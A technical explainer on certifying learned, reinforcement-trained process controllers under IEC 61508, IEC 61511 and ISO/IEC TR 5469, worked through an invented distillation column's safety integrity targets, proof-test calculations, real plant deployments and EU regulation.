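# Certifying Autonomous Industrial Controllers Against Rare, Latent Failures

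## Controllers, shutdown systems and the kinds of failure

An industrial controller reads measurements from a plant, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, and adjusts valves, heaters and pumps to keep the process near a chosen state. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these adjustments. The most common rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adjusts a valve based on how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. In recent years, a few chemical and gas plants have used learned controllers, which are trained on data or in simulation, to operate some of their valves.

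Before a plant relies on equipment to prevent harm, someone has to judge whether the equipment fails rarely enough. Engineers call this work functional safety. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4) by how reliable they must be. The judgement is hardest when failures are rare and their causes are hidden, because a controller can run for years without an accident and still contain a fault that only an unusual combination of conditions will trigger.

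### An invented column and its trip

The example plant is an invented distillation column, a tall vessel that separates two liquids by their boiling points. All figures for it are made up. At the bottom, a steam-heated exchanger called the reboiler boils the liquid. Vapour rises through the column to a water-cooled condenser, which turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid returns to the column as reflux, which sharpens the separation, and the rest leaves as product. Pressure in the column rises if the reboiler makes vapour faster than the condenser can remove it. The column normally runs at 4 bar above atmospheric pressure, and its vessel has a design pressure of 8 bar.

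Once a minute, the learned controller reads the column's measurements and sets the heat and flows by choosing positions for the steam, reflux and product valves. Its makers trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results, here pure product and low steam use. They then froze it, so it does not keep learning in service.

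The independent trip only shuts off the steam at high pressure. This is a safety function, meaning an action that brings a plant to a safe state when a stated hazard arises. The trip has its own pressure transmitter, logic solver (a small safety computer) and shutoff valve on the steam line. At 6 bar the logic solver cuts power to the valve's actuator, a spring drives the valve shut, and the heat stops. The valve stays shut until an operator resets it. A real column would also have a mechanical relief valve, but the invented arithmetic omits it to keep to two layers.

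A second system, rather than the controller, shuts off the steam at 6 bar despite the added cost, mainly because the controller is itself one of the likelier causes of high pressure. If the same computer and valve handled both control and shutdown, a single failure could overheat the column and remove the protection at the same time. The two jobs also have different design requirements. Owners want to retune or retrain a controller whenever they could save steam, and a good controller runs the plant close to its limits because that is often where the savings are. A trip can stay unchanged for years, and its logic is short enough for one engineer to check line by line.

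### Demands, faults and failures

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. On the invented column, a demand would occur if a cooling-water pump failed, or if a learned controller held the steam valve wide open while the condenser was losing capacity.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safety function fails when a demand comes. Equipment deteriorates between tests, so the chance changes from month to month, and engineers usually quote its average over time, PFDavg. Suppose the invented column sees one demand in ten years and its trip has a PFDavg of 0.005. The expected frequency of a demand that meets a dead trip is then

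0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year,

or once in 2,000 years. The multiplication assumes that whatever caused the demand left the trip alone. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components or layers at once, breaks that assumption, and the true frequency can then be much higher.

For safety functions that act continuously or often, the probability of failure per demand is an awkward measure, so engineers use the dangerous failure rate (PFH), the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The invented learned controller carries no safety function, so strictly it has no PFH, but an hourly rate can still describe it. If the controller caused every demand on the trip, one in ten years, it would drive the column to high pressure only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour (one event in 87,600 hours).

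In functional safety, a fault is a defect that can stop an item from doing what it should, and a failure is the event in which the item stops doing it. Either can come first. When a shutoff valve seizes, that failure leaves behind a fault, because the valve can no longer close. In software, the fault is present from the time the programmer makes the mistake, and the failure happens later, when the program runs under the conditions that expose it.

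A latent fault is present but has not yet shown itself in operation or testing. Trips are especially prone to latent faults. A controller's valve moves all day, so if it sticks, levels and temperatures drift and an operator notices. A trip's shutoff valve stays open during normal running whether it works or has seized, so a seized valve may go unnoticed until a demand requires it to close.

### A worn valve and a software mistake

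IEC 61508 divides failures by their cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions arise. An assessor needs different evidence for each, and the hypothetical trip can illustrate both.

Deposits build up on the shutoff valve's stem and the seal around the stem stiffens, until the spring can no longer close the valve. No one can predict exactly when a particular valve will seize, but a large group of similar valves in similar service will seize at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate by counting failures. If the owners of 200 such valves test each one yearly for five years and find 10 seized, the rate is 10 failures in 1,000 valve-years, or about 0.01 per valve per year. That rate also applies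 to another valve of the same type if its service and maintenance are comparable. A test that closes the valve shows that it works that day, and a replacement valve starts without the accumulated wear.

Now suppose the logic solver's program contains a start-up bypass. Pressure swings when the column restarts, so the programmer suppressed the trip for the first thirty minutes but did not foresee a second restart within that time. If one happens, the timer never clears and the trip stays suppressed until somebody reboots the logic solver. Every copy of the program has the same flaw. An engineer who tests the trip during normal operation, by feeding it a false high-pressure signal, will see the valve close correctly every time.

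Counting failures helps little with this flaw. Two hundred copies of the program could run for five years, accumulating the same 1,000 years of experience as the valves, but if no plant restarted twice within half an hour, the record would contain no information about the timer. A double restart would trigger the flaw at any of the 200 sites. Replacing the hardware would not remove the flaw, but correcting the program would remove it permanently. Useful evidence comes from people checking the specification and the code against each other, and from tests that deliberately create awkward sequences of events.

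The division depends on a failure's cause, regardless of what breaks. If a valve fails because it was made from the wrong steel for its fluid, the failure is systematic, even though a physical part broke.

A learned controller runs on hardware that can fail at random like any other, but its learned behaviour does not wear out. Mistakes in that behaviour are systematic, so they recur under the same conditions. If the invented controller's simulator never included a partly blocked condenser, the controller had no practice with one in training. It might respond to the resulting loss of purity by adding steam, which is the worst available move, and it would do so again the next time those conditions arose, though it is uncertain when that would be.

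### Learned controllers in service

The longest public record of a learned controller in a working chemical plant appears to come from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, for ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Neither PID nor advanced process control (which uses a predictive model of the plant to adjust the targets of PID loops) had been able to control two of its valves, because rain or snow could suddenly upset the heat balance. Operators moved the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with the support of Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller. They were trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as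 possible.

The companies moved towards automatic control in steps. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers built a simulated plant from design information and trained the controller in it. They then checked its choices against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Control Global adds that operators spent six months reading the controller's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. The controller moved the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover.

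The older protection stayed in place. Yokogawa lists the existing interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action when a set condition holds) and a control system that works alongside the plant's emergency shutoff and fire protection systems. Engineers also put rule-based limits around the controller, left the alarms active, and gave operators a way to switch it off and return to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said in Control Global that the model "was never the only safety barrier". These accounts describe the types of protection, but they give no trip settings and do not identify which interlocks would act if the two valves went to bad positions.

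After a maintenance shutdown the trial resumed and ran for most of a year, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. The longer run matters more to an assessor than the 35-day run, which took place entirely in winter, because it covered outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. The companies report 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. The baseline is the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not measure the whole plant's consumption. Sakura now says the controller has been in routine service for more than four years, with no problems that he attributes to the model.

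Two of Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the controller changed after a plant shutdown. The 2023 announcement calls the controller robust because "the same AI control model" could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, says a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns or use the word "model" differently. An assessor would want this settled, because if the software changed that April, the 840 hours came from a predecessor of the controller that ENEOS Materials adopted.

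Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same learning algorithm on a larger job. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated programs there directly control acid gas removal, which uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the programs in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's own safety functions. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, describes the safety and interlock functions as fully intact, again without listing them. Initial results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and around 5% less electricity use. Yokogawa said in its announcement that the detailed evaluation was still under way.

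Much less is public about the third case. In January 2026 the petrochemical company Borouge announced that it and the control-system supplier Honeywell had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations in live production at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported what the company called potential gains of up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. The product behind the trial, which Honeywell (2026) introduced in June, makes recommendations and automated decisions and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Neither announcement identifies the process unit or the interlocks that stayed in place. Honeywell also cites predictions 5 to 10 minutes ahead of alarms, but Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) had already reported that figure for a tool that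 advises operators, piloted at Chevron and TotalEnergies, so it does not measure performance at Ruwais.

The missing details matter more at Ruwais than they would at Yokkaichi, where the ENEOS controller trims two valves during ordinary running. Software that steps in when a process becomes abnormal works much closer to the point where the shutdown system is needed, and a wrong move leaves that system less time to act. Other companies keep a person between the software and the process. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, has models that recommend conditions for separating 1-butene by distillation. Chemical Processing reports that under Evonik's published method, operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. However, Evonik is developing automated transfer of the results to its control systems.

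Every performance figure in these cases comes from the companies that sell or use the software, and none of the announcements cites an independent measurement. The figures may still be accurate, but they mostly cover steam, power and cost, and a controller can save a great deal of steam and still have a latent fault.

### A run without accidents

In Yokogawa's case study, staff at Yokkaichi put their controller's reliability at "100%". They also recalled that during the 35 days, operators called to ask if they could stop it because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Nobody needed to stop it, and 100% may well be a fair description of its past reliability.

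An assessor has to judge how the controller will behave in the future, but a record without accidents has several possible explanations. The controller may handle every condition that can arise in the column. It may have a dangerous flaw that nothing has triggered yet. Or it may already have made a dangerous move that a limit, an interlock or an operator corrected before anyone was hurt. Plant logs could help identify the last case, since they can record how often the rule-based limits held the controller back and how often an interlock acted. The companies' published accounts don't include these counts.

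The same history provides even less evidence about the trip. If no demand arose in four years, that period of safe running did not directly test whether the trip would have worked. What can an assessor infer from a run without accidents, about which layer, and for which conditions?

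## Setting the failure target and finding which rules apply

An assessor needs a target failure rate to judge whether four years without an accident is good or bad. Engineers set that target before they weigh any evidence about the equipment, based on the plant's hazards and on what its owner and regulator will tolerate. They also decide at this stage which equipment has to meet it. For the invented column, that decision determines how much anyone must prove about the learned controller.

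### From tolerable accidents to a PFD

The calculation starts with a tolerable accident frequency, which is how often the people responsible for a plant would accept a particular accident, averaged over a very long time or over many similar plants. Countries and industries use different principles to set this figure. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, mentions several of them, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. Under the British principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an owner keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under the French principle GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A learned controller can satisfy one principle and fail the other. For example, it might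 satisfy GAMAB because it is safer than the operators who used to move the valves by hand, but fail ALARP because the owner left out a cheap extra safeguard.

Suppose the owner of the invented column will tolerate an overpressure accident 2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 5,000 years. The column sees 0.1 demands a year. If every demand that meets a dead trip ends in an accident, the largest acceptable PFD is the tolerable accident frequency divided by the demand frequency:

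2 × 10⁻⁴ per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 2 × 10⁻³.

The trip may fail on at most one demand in 500. Engineers call this a risk reduction factor of 500, because the trip has to make accidents 500 times rarer than demands.

The invented calculation assumes that every such demand ends in an accident, which is pessimistic. The vessel might survive some pressure above its design limit, or it might burst when nobody is near. Engineers on real projects often allow for these possibilities, but each allowance loosens the target and needs its own justification.

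The trip described earlier is not good enough, because its PFDavg of 0.005 is two and a half times too high.

### The SIL bands

IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that act on demand and another for functions that act often or continuously. The on-demand scale applies when demands come no more than once a year. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both from the 2010 edition:

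| Level | PFDavg, for functions that act on demand | PFH, for functions that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The invented target of 2 × 10⁻³ and the inadequate trip's 5 × 10⁻³ both fall in SIL 2. A trip could therefore meet a specification of only "SIL 2" and still miss the target, so the specification needs the target number as well as the band.

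A safety function may fail less often than the lower limits of SIL 4, but the standard accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours, however good the equipment. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the same hourly limit and advises designers to prefer simple protective measures to complex ones.

A SIL also sets requirements for how the function is developed. The PFD calculation mostly covers random hardware failures. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher SILs. In the standard, an item's systematic capability is the SIL that its development can support. A SIL 2 trip normally needs both a PFDavg in the SIL 2 range and a systematic capability of at least 2. A learned program inside the trip would have trouble meeting the second requirement,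 even with excellent test results.

The on-demand scale fits software awkwardly. IEC 61508 defines PFD as a kind of unavailability, the probability that an item is unable to act when a demand comes. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* reads this narrowly and argues that a program which restarts between demands is always available. Its PFDavg would then be zero, even if it responded wrongly to one demand in ten. An assessor can also reasonably count a program that is about to respond wrongly as unable to perform its function. Anyone quoting a PFDavg for software should therefore state whether it measures time out of service or wrong responses.

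Software can have a failure rate, although some engineers object that its failures are systematic and chance plays no part. The plant supplies the software's inputs, and the dangerous ones arrive at unpredictable times. A rate for the invented controller therefore describes the controller and its column together. The same software could have a very different rate on a column with a less reliable condenser.

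### Relying on the controller or the trip

In principle, the owner of the invented column could leave out the trip and rely on the controller to keep the pressure safe. The controller would then perform a safety function continuously, so the hourly scale would apply. Dividing 2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per year by 8,760 hours gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3. Someone would have to show that a program trained in a simulator makes an uncorrected dangerous move no more than once in 5,000 years, in whatever conditions the column meets.

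If only the trip is relied on for protection, most of the proof concerns a pressure transmitter, a short piece of logic and a valve. Engineers have established methods for showing that such equipment meets SIL 2. The controller's owner can then present the controller as equipment for saving steam and make no safety claim for it.

If the owner relies on the learned controller's steadiness to avoid spending money on the trip, the controller becomes part of the safety case. The inadequate trip would meet the target if demands came once in 25 years instead of once in ten, since 0.04 × 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the owner might argue that the controller is steady enough to make 25 years realistic. If the controller causes every demand, that claim amounts to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the standards do not allow a figure that low for an ordinary controller.

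The limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11.4 years. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a note from a maker of industrial controllers, cites clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 for this limit. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, has the same limit. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, places it in clause 8.2.2 and calls that clause probably the most argued-over sentence in IEC 61511. The limit is also the top of the SIL 1 band on the hourly scale. Anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming SIL 1 performance and must specify, build and check the controller as a SIL 1 system. The invented controller's rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is just above that band.

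An ordinary controller also has requirements to meet. According to Omron's summary of the clause, the plant's designers must allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour and then demonstrate that the controller achieves the rate they allowed for. They must also identify every reasonably foreseeable way it could fail dangerously, and keep it separate from the safety systems. For a PID loop, engineers can draw on long experience with similar loops, but a learned controller has few comparable predecessors. Its dangerous failures may also involve combinations of valve moves that no engineer would think to list.

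So the demand rate still needs evidence, because the trip's target depends on it. Suppose the owner retrains the controller to save more steam, and it now drives the column to 6 bar once a year instead of once in ten years. The trip is unchanged and its SIL 2 certificate is still accurate, but if it just meets its original target of 2 × 10⁻³, it now lets through 2 × 10⁻³ accidents a year, ten times the tolerable frequency.

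An owner who has doubts about the controller can plan for this by assuming from the start that there will be one demand a year. The required PFD then becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3, and the owner compensates for uncertainty about the software by buying better shutdown hardware. This will often be easier than reducing the uncertainty, because engineers know how to test valves, but it would not protect against a common-cause failure.

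IEC 61511 lets owners take a little credit for ordinary controls. If a cooling-water pump failed on the invented column, the learned controller might cut the steam before the pressure reached 6 bar. According to Kenexis, clause 9.3 caps the credit for such a response at a risk reduction factor of 10, or a PFD of 0.1. Other clauses limit how many times ordinary controls may count in one accident sequence and require the protection to be independent of the cause, so the controller could not count as protection against its own mistake. A standby copy could not count either. Ed Marszal of Kenexis rejects the idea that a control system's hot standby, a second processor ready to take over, amounts to redundancy. With a learned controller, the second processor would run the same trained program and make the same move.

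### How TR 5469 classifies AI

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 were written with rule-based software in mind. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report offers a classification to help engineers decide how far the existing methods will stretch. It sorts AI first by what it does in relation to the safety function. The examples in this table are invented:

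| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A learned program decides when to shut off the steam |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A learned program watches the trip's transmitter for drift |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A learned tool generates the trip's logic |
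| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decision-making in the function | A learned tool suggests extra tests to the trip's engineers |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Sits outside the safety function, with enough separation and control that it cannot affect it | A learned program on an isolated computer predicts product sales |

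The invented controller belongs at level C. TR 5469's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. According to a note, level C includes techniques whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The controller fits that description only while its dangerous moves cause no more than 0.1 demands a year, the rate used in the calculation.

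The other axis is how well engineers can analyse the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify other methods for the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain technology from several classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

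At levels A1 to C, Class I items can follow the existing standards, Class II items need additional requirements, and the report offers no adequate set of requirements for Class III items. The report restricts these levels to systems that learn only during development. At level D, existing risk reduction methods apply regardless of class or technology, and the system may keep learning in service.

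The hypothetical controller meets the restriction on learning because its makers froze it before installation. Its class is harder to determine. An assessor might accept Class II if the makers could define the conditions it will operate in and test its behaviour across them. If they could not, the controller would be Class III at level C, for which TR 5469 has no suitable set of methods, and an engineer would have to look for a design that separates the controller more completely from the safety function.

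Full separation is difficult for anything that influences the process. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, apply TR 5469 to a design for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Their learned models estimate the size of a leak and predict how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, run by a conventional logic solver, closes the valves if the hydrogen becomes concentrated enough to burn. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin put the models at level D because the models play no part in the shutdown and cannot stop it from working.

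That classification is open to doubt. The models are meant to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown. If they succeed, they lower the demand rate, which is TR 5469's example of level C. A forecast that wrongly reassured operators could raise it. Flehmig and colleagues also let the models and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. Their classification is defensible if "no impact on the safety function" means only that the models cannot stop the shutdown from acting. But then the invented controller could also be classified as level D and allowed to keep learning, even though it directly controls the steam valve. Level C is the safer label for both systems.

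### Standards in revision

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a standards catalogue entry, lists the third edition of Part 1, the general requirements, as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The catalogue gives the same date for Part 2, on hardware and systems (Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*), and Part 5, on methods for setting SILs (Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3*). Part 3, on software, matters most for learned systems. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry from Albania's national standards body, lists its final draft at the formal approval stage from 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page puts publication in early 2027.

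The new edition will probably do little to settle how to certify a learned controller. According to Genorma's list of changes, Part 1 clarifies its scope on AI, human factors and security, and limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The list gives clause numbers for human factors and security but none for AI, which suggests that Part 1 will mostly refer readers to other documents on AI. Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, which should affect the trip more than the controller.

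In the consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), written before the final drafts of the new edition, Anton Alexeev expected some provision for non-deterministic algorithms (programs that need not give the same output every time) but little detail. He implied that the subject was far from ready. He also asked how much statistical testing of such a program is enough, a question the new edition seems unlikely to answer. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 already has a method for calculating this for ordinary software.

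More specific rules for AI should come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned three-part successor to TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system. The invented column is an example of the last. Engineers are meant to use the document alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace the SIL calculation. Part 2 will offer guidance. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is drafting the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

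Part 3 will give examples of application, which may be the most useful to an assessor with no precedent to follow. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's Serbian catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. It was still a committee draft then, so the text could change substantially. A company can learn from these drafts but can't yet certify anything against them.

Process plants still use IEC 61511 as their everyday standard. A collection IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 text of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the cap of 10 on credit for ordinary controls therefore apply to learned controllers by default, though the committee wrote them for conventional control loops.

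### Law and voluntary standards

None of these documents is a law. The certification company Nemko describes ISO/IEC TR 5469 as guidance without mandatory requirements. IEC 61508 contains requirements, but a company takes them on by choice or by contract. Gofore notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, meaning that the EU has not formally linked it to a law. A manufacturer who follows it therefore does not get the presumption, which a harmonised standard gives, that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

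A voluntary standard can be hard to avoid. Britain's COMAH regulations require operators of major-hazard sites to prevent serious accidents and, at the larger sites, to submit a safety report. The regulator, HSE, tells its assessors in *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* to compare control and shutdown systems with accepted good practice, and names IEC 61511 as an example. An operator could use another method, but would have to persuade an inspector that it protects people equally well.

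The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and applies from January 2027. It requires an independent notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they are sold. The same rule covers systems with such behaviour when a manufacturer builds them into a machine to perform a safety function. It is unclear whether the wording covers a program frozen before delivery, because its behaviour evolved during training but no longer does.

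That argument does not arise for the invented controller, because it performs no safety function. It would arise if the owner claimed that the controller prevented overpressure, so the choice of which layer to rely on can have legal as well as technical consequences. The Machinery Regulation may also apply to only part of this plant. A distillation column is mainly pressure equipment, which has its own EU law, and the regulation more naturally covers the pumps and compressors around it.

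Until this summer, manufacturers of machinery with AI in a safety role faced overlapping EU requirements under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both laws. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. An annex to the AI Act lists other product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where the sector's own law is the main source of requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives the risk of overlap as the official reason.

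The move exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. In principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. They still have safety duties under the Machinery Regulation, including having a notified body assess self-evolving safety components.

Manufacturers still have few official technical details to work from. In May, before the Omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised them to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. On that advice, a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore TR 5469 or the TS 22440 drafts. Neither has legal force, but after an accident a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful engineer could have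 known.

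## Proof testing the shutdown hardware

The invented column needs a trip with a PFDavg of no more than 2 × 10⁻³, or one failure in 500 demands. Its owner can't check this by counting failures, because at one demand every ten years, 500 demands would take 5,000 years. Engineers instead estimate how often the hardware breaks and how long each break stays hidden, and calculate the PFD from those estimates. How long a break stays hidden depends mainly on proof tests, which are done periodically to reveal dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics miss.

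### Failures that diagnostics miss

Some of the trip's failures are safe. If its power supply fails, the spring shuts the steam valve and the owner loses only production. A dangerous failure leaves the trip unable to act, so it matters how soon someone finds it. The logic solver can raise an alarm within seconds if the cable from the pressure transmitter breaks, because the signal falls below any value a working transmitter would send, but a seized shutoff valve raises no alarm.

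Engineers therefore divide the dangerous failure rate into detected and undetected parts. Detected failures add little to the PFD if repairs are quick. If the invented trip has one such failure every 100 years and each repair takes three days, it is out of action for three days in 36,500, which adds about 8 × 10⁻⁵. An undetected failure can last until the next proof test, or longer if the test misses it.

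Proof test coverage is the fraction of otherwise undetected dangerous failures that a proof test reveals. A low figure can be misleading. The safety certification company exida illustrates this with a hypothetical product that has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. If the product's diagnostics catch 10 of them, a proof test that finds 72 of the remaining 90 has 80% coverage and leaves 18 hidden. If better diagnostics catch 90, the same proof test finds only 2 of the remaining 10, so its coverage falls to 20% even though only 8 failures stay hidden. Coverage is therefore a poor way to compare products, although the PFD calculation requires it.

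### One channel with a perfect test

A channel is one complete chain from sensor to valve, and the invented trip has one. Let λ be its rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between proof tests. Suppose the channel works when a test ends. If λ is constant, the chance that the channel has failed by a time t after the test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. The chance of a dead channel therefore climbs in a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, when the technician finds any fault and repairs it. The average is half the peak:

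PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

The column's original trip had a PFDavg of 0.005, which is what this formula gives for a valve that seizes at a rate of 0.01 per year and has a test every year. Suppose the owner replaces that trip with a better one, for which λ is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one undetected dangerous failure in about 285 years. With yearly tests,

4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2 = 1.75 × 10⁻³.

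The new trip meets the target with about 12% to spare, but the inputs are much too imprecise to support such a fine margin. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, cautions that such results are not true values and recommends using them to compare designs and follow trends in operation.

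The formula also assumes a perfect proof test. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists what that requires. Test conditions must match those of a real demand. The test must reveal every undetected dangerous failure and introduce no new ones, and repairs must leave the equipment as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes realistic enough.

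A constant λ is another simplification. Bill Mostia, a safety engineer writing in Control Global's *SIS*, points out that plugging, corrosion, erosion and sticking depend on time and the process. A valve that collects deposits is more likely to seize in its tenth year than in its first, so a single average rate understates how likely an old valve is to fail.

The short formula also leaves out the time the test takes. If the hypothetical column keeps running while technicians disable the trip for four hours a year, the trip is unavailable for 4 of 8,760 hours. This adds 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, bringing the total to 2.2 × 10⁻³, which misses the target. The owner could test during a shutdown instead, or station an operator at the steam valve for those four hours.

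The average PFD is only useful if demands are equally likely at any time between tests. Just before a test, the invented trip's PFD is 3.5 × 10⁻³, twice its average. If most demands came in late summer, when the cooling water is warmest, and technicians tested the trip every autumn, most demands would come when its PFD was near its maximum. Moving the test to early summer would lower the PFD during those demands at little cost.

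### Faults that survive every test

Suppose that in the yearly test on the column, a technician closes off the transmitter from the column, applies 6 bar with a hand pump, and watches the steam valve close. This checks the transmitter, the logic and most of the valve's movement, but a plug of solids in the narrow tube between the transmitter and the column would go unnoticed. The test also doesn't show whether the closed valve would hold back steam at full pressure.

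Let C be the coverage and L the service life, meaning the time until the owner replaces the equipment or rebuilds it to as-new condition. Faults that the test can reveal arise at a rate of Cλ and last half a test interval on average. The others arise at a rate of (1 − C)λ and last, on average, half the service life:

PFDavg ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.

With 80% coverage and a 15-year life (131,400 hours), the invented trip has

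(0.8 × 1.75 × 10⁻³) + (0.2 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ × 131,400 ÷ 2) = 1.40 × 10⁻³ + 5.26 × 10⁻³ = 6.7 × 10⁻³.

That is still in the SIL 2 band but more than three times the target. Most of it comes from the 20% of faults that no test reveals. The column should place one or two demands on the shutdown hardware in 15 years, so the accident could be the first sign of such a fault.

The result is very sensitive to coverage. These figures are for the invented trip with yearly tests and a 15-year life:

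| Coverage | PFDavg | Overpressure accidents, at 0.1 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75 × 10⁻³ | One in 5,700 years |
| 99% | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | One in 5,000 years |
| 95% | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | One in 3,400 years |
| 90% | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | One in 2,400 years |
| 80% | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | One in 1,500 years |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10⁻² | One in 710 years |

At 80% coverage, more frequent testing cannot make the trip reliable enough. Even with daily tests, the faults the test misses would still contribute 5.26 × 10⁻³ to the PFDavg. The owner could rebuild the trip about every 20 months instead, but improving the test is more practical. If the technician applied pressure through the connecting tube and checked the closed valve for leaks, coverage might reach 95%, and a rebuild every three years would then bring the PFDavg down to 1.9 × 10⁻³.

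The calculation treats coverage as the share of faults that the test can detect, so it assumes that the test misses the remaining faults every time. Rausand and Lundteigen note that coverage can also mean the chance that a test catches a fault when one is present, but they set the difference aside. If each yearly test of the invented trip had an independent 80% chance of catching any fault, a fault missed one year would probably be caught the next, and the PFDavg would be about 2.6 × 10⁻³ instead of 6.7 × 10⁻³. This second meaning fits faults missed through a technician's carelessness, but not a blocked tube outside the scope of the test, which even a careful technician will miss every year. An assessor who sees "80%" in a calculation should ask which meaning it uses.

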